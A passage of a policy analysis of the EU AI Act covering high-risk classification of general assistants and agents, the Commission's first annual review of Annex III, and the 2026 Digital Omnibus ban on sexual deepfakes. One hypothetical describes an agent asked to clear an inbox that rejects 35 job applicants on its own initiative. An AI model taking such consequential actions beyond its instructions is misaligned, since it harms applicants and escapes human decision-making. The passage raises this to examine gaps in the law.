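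But a maker that doesn't mention hiring has probably never regarded its assistant as high-risk, so the supermarket would have no recruitment instructions to follow. The supermarket could even become a provider itself, depending on what "has not been classified as high-risk" means in Article 25. If it means the maker's own classification, the maker's mistake might shift the provider's duties to the supermarket. If it means the correct legal classification, the maker keeps those duties. The second reading seems fairer, because under the first a maker could gain by misclassifying its product.

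**The maker clearly excludes hiring.** The maker states in its manual, contract and sales presentations, and on its website, that customers must not use the assistant to select staff. The assistant is therefore not high-risk. Its maker has only the chatbot disclosure duty and, if it also supplies the model, the duties for general-purpose models. If the supermarket's head office uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, it changes the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

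The supermarket would be badly placed to do that job because it would need technical documentation for software it didn't write and can't examine. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and hand over the necessary information, but not if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the supermarket took good advice, it would therefore buy a proper recruitment tool, which would be a good result for applicants.

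Suppose the exclusion is just as clear, but a branch manager, without head office knowing, pastes in the forty applications and asks for the best five. It's not clear that this changes the assistant's intended purpose, because the Act defines that purpose by reference to the provider's documents, and a single prompt doesn't change them. One could call it misuse, but then nobody has the provider's duties, and the applicants lose the protection that the high-risk tier was meant to give them. However, Article 25 expressly lists deployers among those who can change a system's purpose, and a deployer will usually do so by using the system for something new.

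The case for treating the supermarket as a provider is stronger if head office saves the prompt, names it "CV screener" and sends it to every branch, because the supermarket has then made a hiring tool for its own use and put its name on it. In its draft, the European Commission does not specify at what point between one prompt and a company-wide tool a user becomes a provider. It is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

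The technical method should not matter much here. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, suggest that deployers might adapt a system with written prompts instead of fine-tuning so that they can deny having made a substantial modification. That could work for a system that is already high-risk, but it would help the supermarket less, because the rule on changed purposes does not require a technical change.

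### When an agent takes up the screening

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as searching files, sending emails and operating other software. The Act has no separate category for agents. In the same answers to common questions, the European Commission considers that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, though it calls its thinking on them preliminary.

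The draft guidelines treat agents as a case of linked systems. If several AI systems together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission assesses them as one. Its clearest example is software for judges that groups the facts of similar claims, searches past decisions and suggests text for the judgment. The grouping alone might be exempt as preparatory work, but the whole package is high-risk. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a hiring tool into parts that look harmless. A component is excluded only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision. The same approach applies to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

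Suppose the supermarket tells an agent to fill the cashier's job by Friday. The agent writes and posts an advertisement, reads the forty applications, turns down thirty-five and books five interviews. The supermarket didn't explicitly ask it to rank applicants, but the European Commission defines recruitment as the whole process from finding candidates to signing a contract, and the request covers that process. A separate program that only booked the interviews would qualify for an exception, but this agent also selects the candidates. If the maker sold the agent for recruitment, or for general office work without restricting its use, the maker is the provider of a high-risk system. If the maker clearly excluded hiring, the responsibility probably moves to the supermarket.

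A vaguer instruction causes more trouble because it can lead to screening that no person intended. The manager asks the agent to clear the branch's inbox, which contains the forty applications. The agent sends thirty-five refusals as the quickest way to deal with them. The maker had excluded hiring and the manager had not thought about it, but the rejected applicants have still lost their chance of the job.

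The test handles this case badly because it depends on what was intended before the product went on the market, while the agent chooses its steps afterwards. Paragraph 12 helps only if the maker failed to exclude hiring. A regulator could argue that a maker who sells an agent with access to company email must make it ask for approval before it rejects anyone, since written limits do little to constrain software that picks its own subtasks. This would be a sensible rule, but paragraph 12 covers how providers describe their products and does not mention technical blocks. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, makes the wider point that a system can change tiers when someone applies it in a new context; with an agent, that can happen in the middle of a task.

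### Presenting a high-risk product as a general one

Companies have an incentive to use these uncertainties. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. They study "avoision", meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In one of their examples, a company has a product for schools that may be high-risk if the company describes it as an education system. The company may reach the same pupils with fewer duties if it presents the product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

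This is a prediction about what companies might do. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was still little evidence of firms avoiding the Act in practice, and that the courts had not yet interpreted it. They note that companies already offer AI described as "general-purpose" to schools, although a company may have innocent reasons for that.

Paragraph 12 counters this strategy fairly directly. Calling the school product general no longer helps, because a broad description without limits now covers the high-risk uses. The company would have to exclude exam grading and the other listed uses everywhere, which is difficult if schools are its main customers.

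The draft does less to address another strategy described in the same study, in which a provider describes its product's uses as narrowly as possible. The provider then has less to test, and a customer who goes beyond the description may take over the provider's duties under Article 25. Paragraph 12 makes this strategy more attractive, because a consistent exclusion is now the main way for a general assistant to stay out of the high-risk tier. Providers will probably write more manuals that exclude hiring, while people go on using assistants for it. Regulators could reduce the problem by checking how customers use a product before accepting an exclusion. Yew and colleagues recommend independent risk assessments, which would at least stop companies from judging their own classification.

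A company can also stay outside paragraph 12, which applies to systems, by selling only a model. The European Commission explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A company that sells access to a model alone has the duties for models, and the firm that turns it into a product for grading exams is the provider of a high-risk system. This division leaves little room for evasion, because the firm that builds the product knows what it is for. But it creates a loophole if the model's maker also supplies a basic interface and helps schools set it up, while insisting that it sells only a model.

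### How many systems remain unclear

The best-known attempt to measure the uncertainty is from March 2023, before the Act was final. appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems from business functions such as marketing, production and personnel. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not decide about the remaining 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The European Commission had estimated while preparing its proposal that no duties would apply to 85% of all AI systems.

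The two figures measure different things. appliedAI studied a non-random sample of systems that businesses use, many of them in areas close to the Annex III list. It also worked from a draft law, without the final exceptions in Article 6(3) or any official examples. The 2026 guidelines would probably settle many of its unclear cases, especially in recruitment, where the Commission now gives answers for tools as specific as an interview scheduler.

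They would do less for general assistants. appliedAI's reviewers could classify a system once they knew enough about what it did. Under paragraph 12, they would also need the assistant's manual, contracts and advertising. They would have to review the classification again whenever the company rewrote its website or released a more capable model.

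## The first annual review of the EU's high-risk list

Guidelines can clarify the entries in Annex III, but they cannot add new ones. Suppose a letting agency uses software to score applicants for a flat. Annex III lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness, so a score predicting who will pay the rent may be high-risk. A score predicting who will be noisy probably isn't, although it can just as easily lose someone the flat. The European Commission can add tenant screening to the list if it belongs there, and must consider every year whether the list needs changing. The first review, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May and proposed no change to Annex III.

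### How the Commission can change the list

Article 7 allows the Commission to add or modify a use case by delegated act if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least equal to that of the systems already on the list. Tenant screening plausibly falls within the area for essential private and public services. The Commission would have to judge whether it is risky enough, using the article's eleven criteria.

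Several of these criteria favour adding it. The Commission must consider how far people depend on the result and whether they can opt out, and someone who needs a home can hardly avoid every landlord who uses the software. It must also consider any imbalance of power, and landlords have considerable power over applicants when a dozen people want one flat. Other criteria could weigh against adding it, such as the software's benefits and the protection that existing EU law already gives. "Significant concerns" backed by documented allegations also count, so proof of past harm is not essential.

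The comparison with existing entries is vague. Annex III includes software that helps officials examine asylum claims and software that sets the price of health insurance. Article 7 does not specify whether a new use must be as dangerous as the most dangerous of these entries, the least dangerous, or something in between.

The Commission can also delete an entry by delegated act, but it must show that the systems no longer pose significant risks and that the deletion would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. If exam-grading software became more reliable than human examiners, deleting it from Annex III would end its maker's duties to test it and to make human oversight possible. That would seem to lower protection unless another EU law imposed similar duties. The Commission could argue that duties aimed at a risk that has disappeared protect nobody, but a cautious Commission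 may not want to rely on that argument. Entries will therefore probably be easier to add than to remove.

The Commission cannot add or extend the areas themselves. Annex III has no general heading for health care, for example, so a fitness app that gives dangerous dieting advice could probably be added to the list only if Parliament and the Council amended the Act. *Article 112* of the Act requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the areas need changing. The Commission may propose an amendment sooner if it sees the need.

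### How long a change would take

Under *Article 97* in the European Commission's amended text, the Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either stops the act. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner.

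The Commission has no deadline for drafting a new entry. If it already had good evidence on tenant screening, it might need about three months to write the entry and consult the experts. Parliament and the Council would then have three months to scrutinize it, so the entry could become binding roughly six months after the Commission decided to act, or nine if either institution wanted more time.

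A change that began with an annual review would take longer, although Article 7 does not require the Commission to wait for one. The incident data for the first review ended on 31 May 2025, and the report appeared almost 12 months later. At that pace, a binding entry would come about 18 months after the data ended. An incident from January 2024, the first month the Commission examined, would be almost three years old by then. Legislation can be faster, as with the Digital Omnibus, which took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its adoption in July 2026.

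It is also unclear when the Commission can first use its power. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. It exempts the Commission's duty to issue classification guidelines from the delay, but not Article 7. On a strict reading, the Commission could not adopt a new entry before that date, and the entry would take effect in March 2028 at the earliest, after three months of scrutiny.

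However, Article 97 grants the power from August 2024, and an annual review would have little point in the early years if the Commission could not act on it. The Commission also writes that monitoring and revision apply even before the high-risk rules do. It therefore seems more sensible to read the law as letting the Commission act before those rules apply. The question makes little practical difference to tenants for now, because even the uses already on the list carry no high-risk duties until December 2027.

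Either Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise, the power lasts for five years and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal. The annual reviews continue only as long as the Commission has this power.

### The evidence behind the first review

Article 112 obliges the Commission to assess each year whether Annex III and the list of bans need amending, and to report to Parliament and the Council. It does not require the Commission to amend either list. For the first review, officials sought input from national governments, held a public consultation and reviewed a database of incidents.

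The governments gave their views in May and June 2025, through working groups of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. Many saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They mostly cited timing, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the Commission had not issued its guidelines. One government suggested adding AI that public authorities use to decide on licences, such as licences to drive, own a gun or work with explosives. The Commission found little evidence that such systems were risky enough to add, and decided to keep monitoring them.

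The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 56 from civil society organisations and five from consumer organisations. About 20% of respondents wanted new entries, wider entries or new areas. The European Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied, so the result doesn't show that the other 80% were content with the list. Many may have skipped the question because the consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules.

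The incidents came from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI to collect reports of harm and near harm from public sources, mostly the media. It held 3,791 incidents for the period from January 2024, just after negotiators had settled the Act, to the end of May 2025. The Commission sorted them according to which rules might apply:

- Almost half were outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU law. They included copyright disputes, privacy violations and military uses.
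- About 10% probably came under the rules for regulated products. Most of these involved medical devices or self-driving vehicles.
- Some involved deepfakes without a proper label, which the Act's transparency duties address, and some were hypothetical risks that had not yet harmed anyone. The Commission gives no figure for these, but the other shares leave roughly 10%.
- About 30% deserved a closer look. Two thirds of these were banned practices or possible candidates for a ban, and one third probably fell within an Annex III area.

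The evidence on Annex III therefore comes from about a tenth of the incidents, or roughly 380. The European Commission concluded that existing entries probably covered a "substantial portion" of them. Examples include software that scans CVs, an algorithm that wrongly flagged people on housing benefit as possible fraudsters, and software that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence. This is a point in favour of use-based classification, because the Commission had drafted much of the list by 2021 and had foreseen many of the things that went wrong in these areas three or four years later.

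In other incidents the use was not on the list, but the Commission did not consider it dangerous enough to add. For example, it reasoned that police cameras that detect traffic offences pose less risk than the police systems already in Annex III, because these offences are usually administrative and have milder consequences than criminal ones. That left a "considerable number" of incidents that fell within one of Annex III's areas but did not clearly match any use case listed there.

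### Uses that fall between the entries

Many of the unmatched incidents were political disinformation campaigns, mostly using deepfake videos and images. Under justice and democratic processes, Annex III lists systems intended to influence elections or voting. But the maker of an ordinary image generator doesn't intend it for that purpose, even if someone uses it that way. The European Commission points out that labelling duties, the EU's rules for online platforms and its law on political advertising already deal with part of the problem. It planned to use the classification guidelines to clarify what the existing entry covers.

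The consultation produced a longer list of possible gaps. Respondents asked about AI used for:

- tenant screening, and decisions about who can have a telephone or utility contract;
- access to social housing and welfare benefits, which they wanted the list to mention explicitly;
- insurance other than life and health cover, such as motor and home policies;
- emergency decisions such as evacuations and lockdowns;
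- debt collection, where energy, telecoms and financial companies increasingly use AI;
- critical infrastructure, where the list covers only safety components.

The Commission decided to monitor all of these, along with companion and self-help chatbots. It wants evidence of actual harm, and for debt collection it also wants to know how widely companies use such systems. In its conclusion, it singled out only one gap, which was that none of the bans covered sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers closed that gap in July.

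Waiting makes more sense for some of these uses than for others. A new entry on disinformation would probably achieve little, because propagandists, like hackers, would ignore the high-risk requirements. But debt collectors and letting agencies are ordinary businesses that can follow such rules, and their software suppliers know what the software is for. If their uses of AI are dangerous enough, the Commission can add them to the list by delegated act.

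Tenant screening is a particularly strong candidate for addition to the list. Wang and colleagues group it with hiring and lending, which are both already listed, so the Commission could argue that it carries a comparable risk. The Commission might still prefer to wait if the final guidelines treat most tenant scores as credit scores, since a separate entry would then add little.

### What the data could not show

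A database built from news reports contains the harms that journalists hear about. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, but a rejected tenant often doesn't know that software was involved, and so can't tell a newspaper about it. The database therefore probably overrepresents deepfakes relative to unfair decisions about housing or credit. This may be one reason disinformation stands out in the incidents, while tenant screening and debt collection came up in the consultation.

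The European Commission acknowledges that the databases are incomplete and unverified, and that many of the incidents they record happened outside Europe. But it still treats an absence of incidents as some evidence of low risk. When one government raised concerns about AI for personalised learning, the Commission replied that most software for independent study was not risky enough to list, partly because it had found no incidents. A tutoring program that gave some children easier material than they needed would not make the news, so the databases could miss that kind of harm.

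The lack of exact figures is another weakness. The Commission used phrases like "considerable number" because the short summaries in the database often did not allow a firm classification. That is honest, but the unmatched incidents could number 50 or 200 of the 380, and it will be hard to tell from the next review whether the gap has grown.

The Commission's sorting of incidents could not easily reveal an area missing from the high-risk list. The Commission could class an incident as a possible banned practice or place it in an existing area. It had no separate category for harmful uses that fall under the Act but outside the existing areas. This follows from the law, which leaves the areas to the 2028 review.

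The Commission was also looking for missing entries, which is only one way a list can go out of date. It did not examine whether better models had made the uses already on the list safer or more dangerous. The report does not discuss AI agents, although the Commission's draft guidelines from the day before do. The report's data ended almost a year before publication, so it could have included little about agents anyway.

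The Commission and the governments both said they were cautious mainly because the high-risk rules were not yet in force. That is a good reason not to judge how well the rules work, since no company had yet had to comply with them and the national authorities had no inspections or complaints to learn from. It is a weaker reason for leaving a use off the list, because the harm that tenant-screening software does to tenants doesn't depend on whether the rules for hiring software are in force.

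Waiting for experience could also take a long time. The Commission thinks it will need at least a year of experience applying the bans to evaluate them more substantively. If it also wanted a year for Annex III, it would collect evidence until December 2028 and, at the pace of the first review, report in late 2029.

Even then, there may be little evidence on unlisted uses. The European Commission asks national authorities to look out for systems that fall within one of the list's areas but match none of its entries. But the duties to register a system and report serious incidents apply to high-risk systems, so authorities will learn most about uses already on the list. For unlisted uses, the Act therefore meets only half of McCray, Oye and Petersen's standard for planned adaptation, because it allows revision but does little to produce new knowledge. The Commission would probably learn more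 about tenant screening from a few targeted studies, such as sending letting agencies matched pairs of fictional applicants, than from another year of news reports.

### Should the list be closed?

Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that a law based on risk should assess the actual danger of each system, whereas Annex III only lists typical dangerous uses. Harmless software, such as a tool that finds duplicate records, can therefore start out as high-risk because of the sector it is used in. Its maker can claim an exception under Article 6(3) but has to document the reasons. Meanwhile, a health app that does not count as a medical device may pose real risks while its maker has almost no duties. Ebers also doubts that the Commission can update a fixed list quickly enough.

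Ebers's other main objection is to how the list was made. The Act gives criteria for changing Annex III, but no official document explains how legislators applied them to the original areas. The Commission admitted in 2021 that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Ebers concludes that the risk categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". If this is right, it also weakens the test in Article 7, because to add tenant screening, the Commission must show that it is as risky as uses whose own risk nobody properly measured.

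Levy and Perl (2026) make the related complaint in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major AI law defines acceptable risk in numbers. They suggest that an authority set a maximum probability of failure, as aviation rules do for flight controls, and that statistical tests check whether a system stays below it. This could work for an automatic brake, where everyone agrees what a failure is, but would help less with tenant screening, where people disagree about which reasons for rejecting an applicant are fair.

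Ebers recognises a version of this difficulty, arguing that violations of fundamental rights cannot be ranked from trivial to serious. That is hard to reconcile with the demand for risk categories based on evidence and weighed against benefits, since many entries in Annex III are there to protect such rights. Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, a technology trade group, supported the research, though Ebers describes the work as independent. The group's members might welcome a shorter list, but the argument would justify adding entries as well as removing them.

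The best defence of a closed list is that it gives people certainty. A small company that makes recruitment software can read Annex III and know that it has to test and document its product. If the law judged each system separately, the company would first have to assess the software's risk, and it would have an interest in finding that the risk was low. Regulators would have to check thousands of these assessments, often with little evidence. A job applicant who wanted to complain would have to prove that the software was dangerous before the duties applied. Koops described this trade-off between rules that last and rules that people can apply today.

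The defence is convincing for products with a single use, but less convincing for general assistants, which are hard to classify even with a list. Assessing each assistant individually would not help much either, because its risk depends on what users ask it to do.

Ebers wants the Commission to correct Annex III through its guidelines and delegated acts, using better evidence and weighing benefits separately. Supporters of a closed list need the Commission to do much the same, or the list will slowly go out of date. The first review is a little discouraging for both, since the Commission identified several plausible candidates and added none. But one review, held before the rules applied, is not enough to show that the Commission won't use its power to amend the list.

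The review did even less for those who think the list covers too much. Most respondents to the consultation did not want any entries removed, and the Commission did not propose removing any. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Digital Omnibus then only postponed the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

### The second review

The European Commission wrote in May that its next assessment was due in 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission collected most of the evidence for the first report in mid-2025 and published the report the following May, so a similar delay would not be surprising.

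*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commission's AI Office presented a survey of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum. The survey covered AI capabilities, the automation of AI research, and incidents. Including capabilities in the second review would fill an important gap in the first, but it is not clear that the Commission plans to do so.

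The May report did not announce a delegated act on Annex III, and it is also unclear whether officials have begun to draft one. Under the broader reading of its powers, the Commission still has time to add an entry on tenant screening before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The entry would be in force by then if the Commission adopted it by the beginning of September and neither Parliament nor the Council objected or asked for an extension.

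## The EU's 2026 amendment: a new ban and later deadlines

The Commission can add tenant screening to Annex III by itself, but only Parliament and the Council can ban a practice or change when the Act's duties begin. In July 2026 they did both with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect about eleven months after the scandal that prompted it. The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for AI in regulated products.

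### From Grok's pictures to a ban

In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its assistant Grok the ability to edit pictures. Users of the social network X, which Grok is part of, soon had it undress women and girls in photographs and shared the results there (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexually explicit images at 3 million, according to Eunews (2026).

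Sexual deepfakes of real people, some of them children, were a problem before Grok's new feature. The European Commission's first annual review, which covered incidents up to May 2025, already included them. Officials checked whether two existing bans in Article 5 might apply, one on manipulative AI and one on AI that exploits vulnerable people. They concluded that neither did, because the systems that make these deepfakes do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour; the victim of a nudification app may never have used it.

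Negotiators had already agreed on the ban when the Commission published this finding in its May 2026 report. In May 2025, most of the national governments consulted had seen no need to change the list of bans, and nine had confirmed this in writing. The Commission then missed its August 2025 deadline for the review, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

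The push for a ban came instead from members of Parliament and national governments. On 15 January 2026, 57 members from the centre-right to the far left asked the Commission for a ban. France and Spain proposed one in the Council, in a document of 11 February that Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act* describes. According to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, thought the existing laws were enough, starting with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

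Virkkunen had a point about X, because regulators almost immediately began investigating it under the Digital Services Act and EU data protection law. But those laws mainly concern what platforms host and how companies handle personal data. No single EU law prohibited the practice itself (Euronews, 2026). A law on platforms might have had little effect on a small app that edits a photograph and sends it back to the user without hosting anything. By 11 March the Commission had also told a member of Parliament in a letter that the Act's bans did not cover sexual deepfakes (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*).

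The Council added a ban to its negotiating position on 13 March. Parliament's committees approved their own version five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Negotiators had hoped to finish in April, but a dispute unrelated to deepfakes, over the rules for regulated products, delayed them until May. Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

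Lawmakers therefore finished the law a little over six months after Grok's new feature appeared, and gave companies almost five more months to comply. That is quick for the EU. But counted from January 2024, the first month of the Commission's incident data, the ban took 35 months to take effect, and most of that time passed before anyone with the power to change the law was trying to change it.

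EU lawmakers were also lucky, as they had been with ChatGPT. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act, so a bill amending the right law was already open when the scandal broke. Normally only the Commission can propose an EU law, and the commissioner responsible did not think a new one was necessary. With the Omnibus open, Parliament and the Council could add the ban without waiting for her to change her mind. The bill also had to be in force before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin, and it met that deadline with six days to spare. If a similar scandal broke in 2029 with no bill open, a ban could easily take much longer.

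### Does the ban cover a general image model?

The new text has two parts, which the Commission counts as one ban. The first covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, as an earlier EU directive defines it.

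An app sold for undressing people is an easy case, because that is its intended purpose. But Grok is a general assistant, and few companies would advertise a general image editor for this use. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union therefore added a second test. A provider also breaks the law if both of these conditions hold:

- the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification;
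- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that users or others report.

So the ban can cover a general image system, but not merely because the system is able to produce the images it bans. Suppose a company offers an editor that can change the clothes in any photograph. The company may not sell the editor in the EU if it has no filter and anyone can upload a picture of a classmate and get a nude back. The company may sell it if they train the model to refuse, check requests and outputs, and close gaps as people find them, even though the underlying model could still produce such images. The recitals state that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability.

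Under this test, unlike the one for high-risk systems, the provider's duty depends on what people can actually do with the product. Consistent exclusions in the maker's documents can probably keep an office assistant out of the high-risk tier, but they would be a poor defence under the new ban. Usage restrictions are on the list of possible safeguards, but the safeguards together have to prevent the misuse reliably. The Council attempted roughly the same approach in 2022 for every high-risk use. It works better here because the harm is specific and a provider can do something about it. A company can build a filter for nude pictures of real people much more easily than one for unfair hiring.

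The wording may also remain useful as technology improves. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A filter that passes in 2026 could therefore fail in 2029 if better ones exist by then, without any change to the law. But Koops's trade-off still applies. A start-up can't look up which filter is good enough, and the standard may change while it is building one.

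Models that anyone can download are harder to judge. Users can run them without the developer's filters, and people who retrain models often share the results. The recitals allow for this by relating the duty to correct misuse to how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases. The regulation does not settle whether installing someone else's retrained version is a "significant technical modification". The ban applies to systems, so a developer that publishes only a model may also escape it. The provider would then be whoever builds an app around the model, and that person may be anonymous and outside Europe.

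### What the ban leaves out

Parliament's March draft would have exempted any company that had taken measures to restrict such images, as The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026) reports. That might have let a company avoid the ban by adding a token filter, which the requirement that safeguards be adequate and reliable mostly prevents.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, wanted a ban but argued in its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) that lawmakers had to spare legitimate uses. The final text partly addresses this concern by excluding from the ban cartoons, nudes of people nobody could identify, medical simulations and anything the person shown has explicitly agreed to. It also doesn't prohibit brightening an existing nude photograph, because that exposes nothing more.

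The ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, which may disappoint some victims. AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie circulated during the debate, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. A system that made only such pictures would probably remain legal under the Act, however humiliating they were. Lawmakers needed to set some limit, since a ban on any unwelcome picture of a person in underwear could have covered swimwear advertising tools. But this limit is easy to identify, and providers may design systems that stay just within it.

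The ban on using such systems is narrower than the ban on selling them. It applies only to deployers who intend to make the prohibited material, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately. A teenager at home who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate therefore does not break the AI Act, though he may well break criminal law. This division seems sensible, since product regulators are much better placed to deal with the company behind the app than to police teenagers.

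Enforcement was uneven when the ban began. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) describes national authorities as the main enforcers. In late November, 81 members of Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework, according to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The deadline for naming an authority had been 2 August 2025, as the Austrian Greens noted (Grüne, 2026).

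These gaps matter less for Grok than for small apps. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for systems built into the largest platforms, and for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. Grok on X appears to qualify on both grounds. A small nudification app would normally fall to a national authority, and Austria had no authority to receive complaints.

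### The standards that weren't ready

The high-risk duties were due to begin for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026. Many of these duties are stated in general terms. The maker of CV-sorting software, for example, must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act sets no error rate and no method for measuring one. Lawmakers left such details to harmonised standards, technical documents written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. A company that follows these standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover, but it may show compliance in another way.

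The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the law the standards were meant to explain. The two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. According to the European Parliament, the rest were still under development at that point.

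The Omnibus gives this as a main reason for the delay. It also cites member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The duties for Annex III uses now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Businesses had pressed for a delay well before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapping. The argument is strongest for small firms. A twelve-person firm that sells a CV sorter may have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means and then redo the work when the standard appears, while a large software company can pay lawyers and engineers to work it out.

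Civil-society groups objected that the Commission was weakening people's rights in the name of simplification. In November 2025, more than 120 organisations called on it to halt the wider digital package that included the Omnibus. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects in early 2027 will have to rely on existing discrimination and data protection law, without the testing and oversight that the AI Act was due to require from August 2026. The delay also rewards lateness by giving more time to governments that missed their own deadline for naming authorities.

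Both sides are partly right, and the Omnibus could have done more to satisfy both. It postponed nearly the whole package, including duties that hardly depend on technical standards. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it is using AI to rank them, or to put a competent person in charge of the software. Lawmakers could have let those duties begin in August 2026 and delayed only the technical requirements. The best argument against doing so is that employers must first know whether their software is high-risk, and the Commission had published only draft guidelines on that.

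Lawmakers did not wait for standards before imposing the ban. Providers of image systems had less than five months after the law entered into force to work out for themselves what counts as an adequate safeguard, with penalties far higher than those for most high-risk breaches. Lawmakers accepted legal uncertainty where they thought the harm was intolerable, but not for hiring software. That may be the right choice, but the missing standards did not make the delay inevitable.

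### A date tied to the standards

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the Annex III duties begin six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were sufficiently available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date.

Tying the date to the standards would have started protection as soon as companies could reasonably provide it. But a firm can't plan a product launch around an announcement that might come in March or in October. The mechanism would also have given companies a reason to delay the standards, since industry experts do much of the work in the committees that write them. And the Commission would have had to decide what "sufficiently" meant, with lobbyists on both sides.

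The fixed date may make little difference in practice. The flexible version would have started the duties earlier only if the Commission had confirmed before June 2027 that the standards were ready. With one harmonised standard published by October 2026, this was possible but far from certain.

The fixed date has a different weakness in that it doesn't guarantee the standards will be ready. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is to have the supporting material ready "in due time". If most of the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, companies will probably ask for another postponement, and they could cite this one as a precedent.

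The sixteen-month delay gives companies more time to release products that qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type, so a company that starts selling a CV sorter in November 2027 can still sell it in 2030 without meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

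The exemption may not last for software that changes quickly. A recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model is likely to get a new model every year or so, and one of these updates will eventually count as a significant change. An old scoring formula could stay exempt indefinitely if left unchanged. The rule will therefore tend to bring the fastest-changing products under the law first, which suits a law meant to address new capabilities. It also gives companies a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would make a tool fairer.

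The Omnibus also made smaller corrections to the product tier. Software that only improves performance or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless a fault in it would endanger health and safety. Machinery moved to its own EU law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Legislators can correct a definition this way, which neither guidelines nor a new Annex III entry could have done. The legislators did not change the uses listed in Annex III.

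### Seventy-nine months

The first Annex III duties apply in December 2027, about 79 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Drafting and negotiation up to the Act's entry into force took 39 of those months, the planned transition took 24, and the Omnibus added 16.

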